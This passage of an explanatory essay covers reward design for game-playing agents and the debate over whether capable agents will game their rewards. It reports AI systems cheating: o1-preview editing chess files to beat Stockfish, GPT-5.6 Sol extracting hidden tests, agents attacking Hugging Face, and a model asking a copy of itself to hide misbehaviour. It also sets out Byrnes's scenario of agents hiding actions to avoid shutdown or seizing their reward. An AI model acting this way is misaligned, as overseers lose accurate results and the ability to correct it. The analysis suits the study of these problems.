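In one match, DeepNash could have captured an enemy piece of rank 6 with its own 9 but did not consider the move, probably because it would have revealed the 9. In another, DeepNash had lost two strong pieces, but its opponent had revealed the ranks of many of its own best ones. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. A reward for captures that was not potential-based would have encouraged the agent to give away information for material.

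DeepNash also had help outside the reward. The rules DeepMind used ended a game in a draw after 200 moves in a row without an attack, so aimless play could not go on forever. After training, a filter removed very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. Training took about 7.2 million updates on 768 games each.

Later work suggests that part of the difficulty lay in the training methods. Sokota and colleagues (2026) reached superhuman play in Stratego with a single learner that uses a policy gradient, a general-purpose method that makes an action more likely when it leads to better results than expected. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes research that challenges the long-held assumption that methods built on game theory would clearly beat policy gradients in games with hidden information. In that research, according to Straka, Lisý and Schmid, a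 well-tuned policy gradient matched or beat the specialised methods on standard test games. Some of the techniques in earlier projects may therefore have made up for poor tuning, though these tests did not include StarCraft II.

### Where designers kept the extra rewards

Standard methods can still fail with the win signal alone. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents FightLadder, a platform for training agents on fighting games such as Street Fighter. Its baseline agents could not learn to play well when their only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Ding instead rewarded them for damage dealt, penalised them for damage taken, and added a bonus for winning.

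The agents also struggled to learn special moves, powerful attacks that require an exact sequence of button presses, so the platform offers each one as a single action. Like the Generals.io curriculum, this outside help makes a rare success common without changing what counts as success.

The damage reward can give both sides a reason to trade blows. If each point of damage dealt earns 1 and each point taken loses only 0.5, two fighters who each lose 10 points of health both gain 5, so the fight is no longer zero-sum. OpenAI removed this side effect from its own reward by subtracting the enemy team's average. Ding lets users adjust these weights to make an agent more or less aggressive, so the weights affect how it plays as well as how fast it learns.

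Tencent's agent for Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2, also kept a shaped reward. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 17 reward entries, only one of which rewards destroying the enemy's home base, which wins the game. That entry is worth 2.5, the same as gaining 500 gold. The agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked public players.

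Tencent also used a curriculum, but to deal with the number of possible line-ups, which is more than 200 billion with 40 heroes to choose from. The researchers first trained separate networks on four fixed match-ups, then trained one network to imitate them all, and finally let it play random line-ups. This took 336 hours, whereas an agent that played random line-ups from the start was still about 400 Elo points short of the target after 480 hours. Shaping made feedback more frequent, but the agent still needed the curriculum to limit how much it had to learn at once.

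The Honor of Kings results don't show that shaping was necessary. The researchers tested the effects of the curriculum, the value function, the learning rule and the drafting method, but they did not train an agent on wins alone.

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents (2019) learned from shaped rewards that were adjusted according to which agents won. In this first-person video game, two teams try to carry off each other's flag. Each agent in a population had its own internal reward, a set of weights on events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. When an agent won too rarely, it copied the weights of a more successful one, with small random changes. The designers therefore did not have to set the value of each event themselves.

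If an agent's reward weights overvalue tagging, it learns to chase opponents and neglect the flag, loses more often, and eventually has its weights replaced. Each agent learned from a proxy reward, but proxies were kept only if they led to wins. As with OpenAI's win-based ratings, an exact measure of winning helped correct an inexact training reward.

### How much larger are Dota 2 and StarCraft II?

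Straka, Lisý and Schmid chose Generals.io partly because it is light enough for an agent to be trained on a single GPU. The largest board offers at most 4,761 choices per turn, and most are usually illegal because players can move only their own units. OpenAI Five had up to about 17 times as many choices at a typical step, and AlphaStar had far more. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 has about 27 times as many steps as the average Generals.io self-play game.

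Simulation speed makes an even bigger difference. With random moves, the Generals.io simulator can run 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU across many parallel games, while the online game runs at two turns per second. OpenAI's Dota 2 training games ran slower than real time. The Generals.io champion took 672 GPU-hours in total, while OpenAI Five's network updates alone took at least two million GPU-hours, though on older hardware.

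The win-only agents that OpenAI and DeepMind trained in the larger games stayed far below professional level. But both experiments were small compared with the full projects, and may not show what longer training on the win signal would achieve. In Generals.io, the win signal looked clearly inferior after 24 hours of the shaping experiment, yet a longer run on the win signal produced the champion.

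More training on the win signal alone may not be enough in StarCraft II, because some strategies, such as building air units, lose until the agent has mastered them. Generals.io has only one type of unit and fewer such strategies. The closest is probably capturing a neutral castle, which takes 40 to 50 units and then produces one every other turn. The castle replaces those units within 100 turns, early enough in a 730-turn game for the agent to benefit.

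## Does a win condition stay exact when the agent can act outside the intended game?

Giving an agent more possible actions can create new ways to satisfy the same win condition. A Go program can only place stones or pass, so it has to play Go to earn its reward. When researchers let agents push objects around a simulated arena or run commands on a computer, some met the stated condition in ways nobody had intended. Researchers disagree about whether designers can keep correcting these failures once agents become good at planning.

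### Why a Go program cannot cheat

On a 19-by-19 board, a Go program has at most 362 actions, one for each point and one for passing. Separate software checks that each move is legal, updates the board and counts the score at the end. The program can affect that software only through its moves. It has no action for restarting a lost game or changing the recorded result.

An agent given more actions can still reach every outcome it could before, and may be able to reach new ones. New actions can therefore let the agent earn reward without playing as intended in a game where this was previously impossible, even if the reward function doesn't change.

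Restricting an agent to legal moves doesn't guarantee that it stays within the intended game. The adversary that attacked KataGo by passing won games that human players would have scored for KataGo, and the Q*bert agent triggered a bug in the game with ordinary joystick moves. But an agent with few available actions can reach fewer such faults.

### Hide-and-seek in a physics simulator

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave their agents far more freedom. Up to three hiders and three seekers play in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents can move in any direction, turn, grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers stay frozen for the first 96 while the hiders prepare.

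In each of the other 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. This reward is much less sparse than one given only at the end of the game. Like a win signal, though, it is zero-sum and gives no credit for any particular way of hiding.

The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.

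The simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box can grab the box and move it along with itself. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. The reward was accurate, because the surfing seekers really did see the hiders. The fault was in the simulated physics. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after the previous new strategy, so a much shorter test would have missed it.

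The hiders learned to defend against the trick by locking all the boxes before building. As in OpenAI Five's self-play, an opponent had a reason to counter it. The defence only partly worked, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to do this.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other exploits from the same project. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others used a fault in how the simulator handles contact between objects to remove the ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In its announcement of the project, OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

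An opponent can't easily punish a hider that has left the arena, so the designers added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that goes too far but stays hidden gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step instead of +1. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside. These penalties kept the agents playing the intended game, whereas OpenAI Five's extra rewards were meant to speed up learning.

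A variant of the game shows how hard it is to predict what behavior a rule will produce. The seekers earned reward for collecting food, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

The designers had slightly penalized hiders for coming too close to the walls after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. When the designers extended this penalty to the whole game, the hiders needed about twice as much experience but still learned to trap the seekers, by staying near the centre and pushing them into the corner with a long box. This did not rely on a fault in the physics, and the hiders' reward was exactly the food they had saved.

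### Language models told to win at chess

The hide-and-seek agents could exploit the simulator only by moving around inside it. In early 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a more direct way to interfere with a game. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers told several models, playing Black, to beat the chess program Stockfish. The models entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for computer commands, which also let them run other programs and change files.

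The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"*. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In some attempts they used Stockfish itself to choose moves, and in others they altered the game's files. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote in its notes that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" and then changed the stored position in its favour.

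The rules of chess were the same as for AlphaZero, but the shell gave the agent additional actions, some of which led to a recorded win without a legitimate game of chess. This shows that a win condition alone doesn't restrict an agent to moves within the intended game.

The cheating rates are harder to interpret. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that people questioned the researchers' conclusions almost as soon as *Time* published the story. The percentages count all attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Stockfish is also so much stronger than these models that they had almost no chance of winning honestly, so the trials provide little evidence of what the models would do in a game they could win.

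The trials tested how finished models interpret an instruction, and didn't train them to win. The instruction to "win against a powerful chess engine" doesn't specify which means are acceptable. A person given the same instruction would probably assume that tampering was not allowed, and o1-preview didn't try to tamper in 63% of its trials.

### Tasks with an automatic check

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model gets a reward if its work passes. This reward is the closest thing language models have to a win signal, and how well it works depends on the checker.

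*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. The proving system accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so AlphaProof's win condition is about as exact as a Go program's. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

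Tests for code are weaker because they cover only some cases. If a test suite checks a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three correct answers will pass without being able to sort any other list. An agent that can also read or change the tests can pass even more easily. The tests are fast and automatic, but they don't meet Wei's condition that a check should closely track quality.

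METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

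METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

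| How METR scores detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a model solves three of ten long tasks, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if those four tasks are left out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

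Evaluation is no longer exact here, because people can agree on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon only if they agree on which successes count and trust that METR detected the cheating. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, but says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material.

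### Could the check teach a model to cheat?

METR tested a finished model, so its figures don't show whether training on automatic checks caused the cheating, but a simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose honest work passes 20% of the time and earns a reward of 1, while an exploit always passes unless a monitor catches it. If a caught exploit earns 0, cheating earns more reward on average unless the monitor catches at least 80% of attempts. If a caught exploit earns −1, that threshold falls to 40%.

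Impossible tasks are worse because honest work on them earns no reward. Without the penalty, an exploit earns more on average unless the monitor catches every attempt. With the penalty, the monitor has to catch more than half of attempts to make exploits earn less than honest work. Developers who train on automatic checks therefore have a reason to remove broken tasks beyond saving computing power.

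The clearest cases of cheating outside training also involve tasks that the agents could hardly complete honestly. In one, the task was to beat Stockfish. In another, an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident, most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given an impossible task by mistake. These cases don't show that difficulty alone causes cheating, because in both the agents could also reach systems outside the task.

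### Rewards from measurements and user feedback

Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to extend reinforcement learning to problems that have no ready-made check. They say agents mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, but not open-ended ones. They count Dota 2 among the earlier successes, but OpenAI Five learned from 21 reward entries, so their description fits the game better than the agent's training.

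Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. Exam results, heart rate, energy consumption and profit could all serve as these rewards. Someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes, but an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on experts' guesses can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue.

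No single signal captures what a user wants, so a neural network would combine several. In a simple version, the reward is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement and each w is a weight that the network sets for the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the measurements might be steps taken, hours of sleep and heart rate. The agent learns to make r large, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. If the agent pushes a user to walk until they are exhausted and the user complains, the weight on steps goes down.

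The proposal therefore doesn't need an exact reward at the start. Silver and Sutton expect that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as they revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system. In their example, an agent making paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. This is a serious limitation because the plan relies on intervention.

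### Byrnes on watching and correcting

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the reward plan in “The Era of Experience” would fail with highly capable agents. He agrees that reinforcement learning agents will probably become very powerful, but objects that an agent can raise any of the proposed reward signals in ways the user would hate. For example, it could attach the user's step counter to a machine that shakes it, or pressure the user to report satisfaction if that is part of the reward.

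Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this if every combination rewards something that becomes dangerous when a capable agent pursues it. Byrnes compares choosing among a hundred signals to moving around in "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

He attributes earlier successes to what he calls the usual agent debugging loop. Designers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like its behavior, they turn it off, change the reward or the environment, and train again. In CoastRunners, for example, they could reward the boat for passing points along the course.

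Byrnes's explanation fits many of the games, and is strongest for those where the reward was inexact or the agents could exploit the environment. OpenAI added a lane penalty when its Dota 2 heroes bunched together, and Baker and colleagues penalised agents for leaving the arena. AlphaZero fits the explanation less well because its +1 and −1 rewards needed no such penalties.

The loop depends on agents being unable to interfere with it. A Go program has no move that stops its designers from retraining it. Byrnes expects that an agent good enough at planning in the real world will treat a possible shutdown like any other obstacle, and might hide what it is doing until the designers can no longer turn it off. He thinks the loop will keep working and producing profitable agents until roughly that point.

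A better reward function would not necessarily help, because an agent chooses a plan by estimating its value before any reward arrives. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge that taking it would be bad, even though it would be highly rewarding. Some even take medicines that block its effect. An agent might similarly decide to change its own reward function. Normally a bad plan produces a poor reward and the agent's estimates improve, but after this plan the correction would come too late.

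Nobody has tested this prediction, because it concerns agents more capable than today's. METR's findings give some support to each side. The cheating METR saw was fairly overt, and METR took that as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to detect worse behaviour. But OpenAI also told METR about a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Byrnes similarly expects developers to train away warning signs without fixing the cause.

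### Would cheating also hold back capability?

The best answer to Byrnes comes from a commenter on his post, who argues that developers can't build extremely capable agents without solving much of the problem he describes. Reward hacking was hardly a concern for AlphaZero, but in open-ended work an agent that games its reward stops getting better at the work. An AI scientist rewarded for papers that look good may learn to write convincing papers with false results instead of discovering anything. Developers would have to fix this to make progress, and the same fix might let them specify how the agent should treat people.

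Byrnes replies that developers have a simple way round this, which is to give a person a reward button to press only when they are sure that the agent has succeeded. Someone who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank and has passed every check. The person can judge the result without knowing how to produce it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. But the agent could become very capable this way and still pursue only button presses, and it would seize the button as soon as it could.

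The commenter objects that human grading is slow and would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes answers that the agent still does the whole job and the person only judges the result. But his button is an extremely sparse reward, and the evidence from games suggests that learning from such rewards takes a lot of practice. The Generals.io champion played about 55 million games, and an agent could not practice founding companies that many times. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument assumes much better learning algorithms than exist now.

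They also disagree about how much important work people can judge even after it is finished. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes thinks this isn't true of AI alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. If he is right, a remedy good enough to make agents profitable might still not produce trustworthy alignment research.

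Transformer reports that even with all detected cheating scored as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence against the strongest version of the commenter's argument, because cheating had not kept the model from becoming highly capable. However, the commenter's claim is mainly about agents far beyond human level.

Byrnes's short-term forecast has not done well either. In the discussion of his 2025 post, he called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model a minor training problem that companies would correct very soon. METR's results a year later suggest that the correction has been slower than he expected, at least for cheating on coding tasks. This fits the commenter's view that patches for one model may not last.

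Another commenter expects developers' fixes to work in every case they test and then fail in more extreme ones. On this view, the outcome depends on how capable agents are when the fixes fail. An early failure would force companies to invest in alignment, and a late one might leave time for AI systems to help with the research. Failure would be most dangerous in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet do reliable work on alignment.

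### Does a chess program want to win?

Byrnes expects capable agents to pursue their goals through any actions available to them. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that chess programs do not support that expectation. The post responds to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. The essay uses chess programs to illustrate how relentlessly a much more general AI might pursue a goal in the real world.

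The assumption that a chess program is trying to win predicts its choices among legal moves very well. But the program doesn't look for extra games to win, try to unsettle a human opponent, or object when the opponent makes an illegal move. The post concludes that winning is not the program's goal in any sense beyond the board.

In the post's argument, a program that wants to win by any means and one that only picks strong legal moves play identical games if legal moves are their only actions. They also get identical rewards, so the win signal can't favour the first over the second. The post adds that any part of the network devoted to the outside world would be wasted, because it wouldn't improve the moves.

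A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* replied that chess programs do pursue a goal, and are safe because they can do so little. Someone could list every possible output of a chess program in advance and confirm that none is dangerous, but nobody can do that for a system that writes text or runs code. The staff member also said that the essay uses chess only to answer people who think AI will never outperform humans at mental tasks or pursue one aim over a long period.

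The original poster answered that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess might become good at it, but the poster expects it would not develop a desire to win, because the training would not reward one.

AlphaZero can't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect a program limited to legal moves to make only legal moves. The Palisade trials are more informative because o1-preview could act outside the board, and in more than a third of its trials it tried to win that way. But the researchers had told it to win, so the trials show that a general model can pursue an instruction by means outside the game, not whether training on chess results alone would ever produce the same behaviour.
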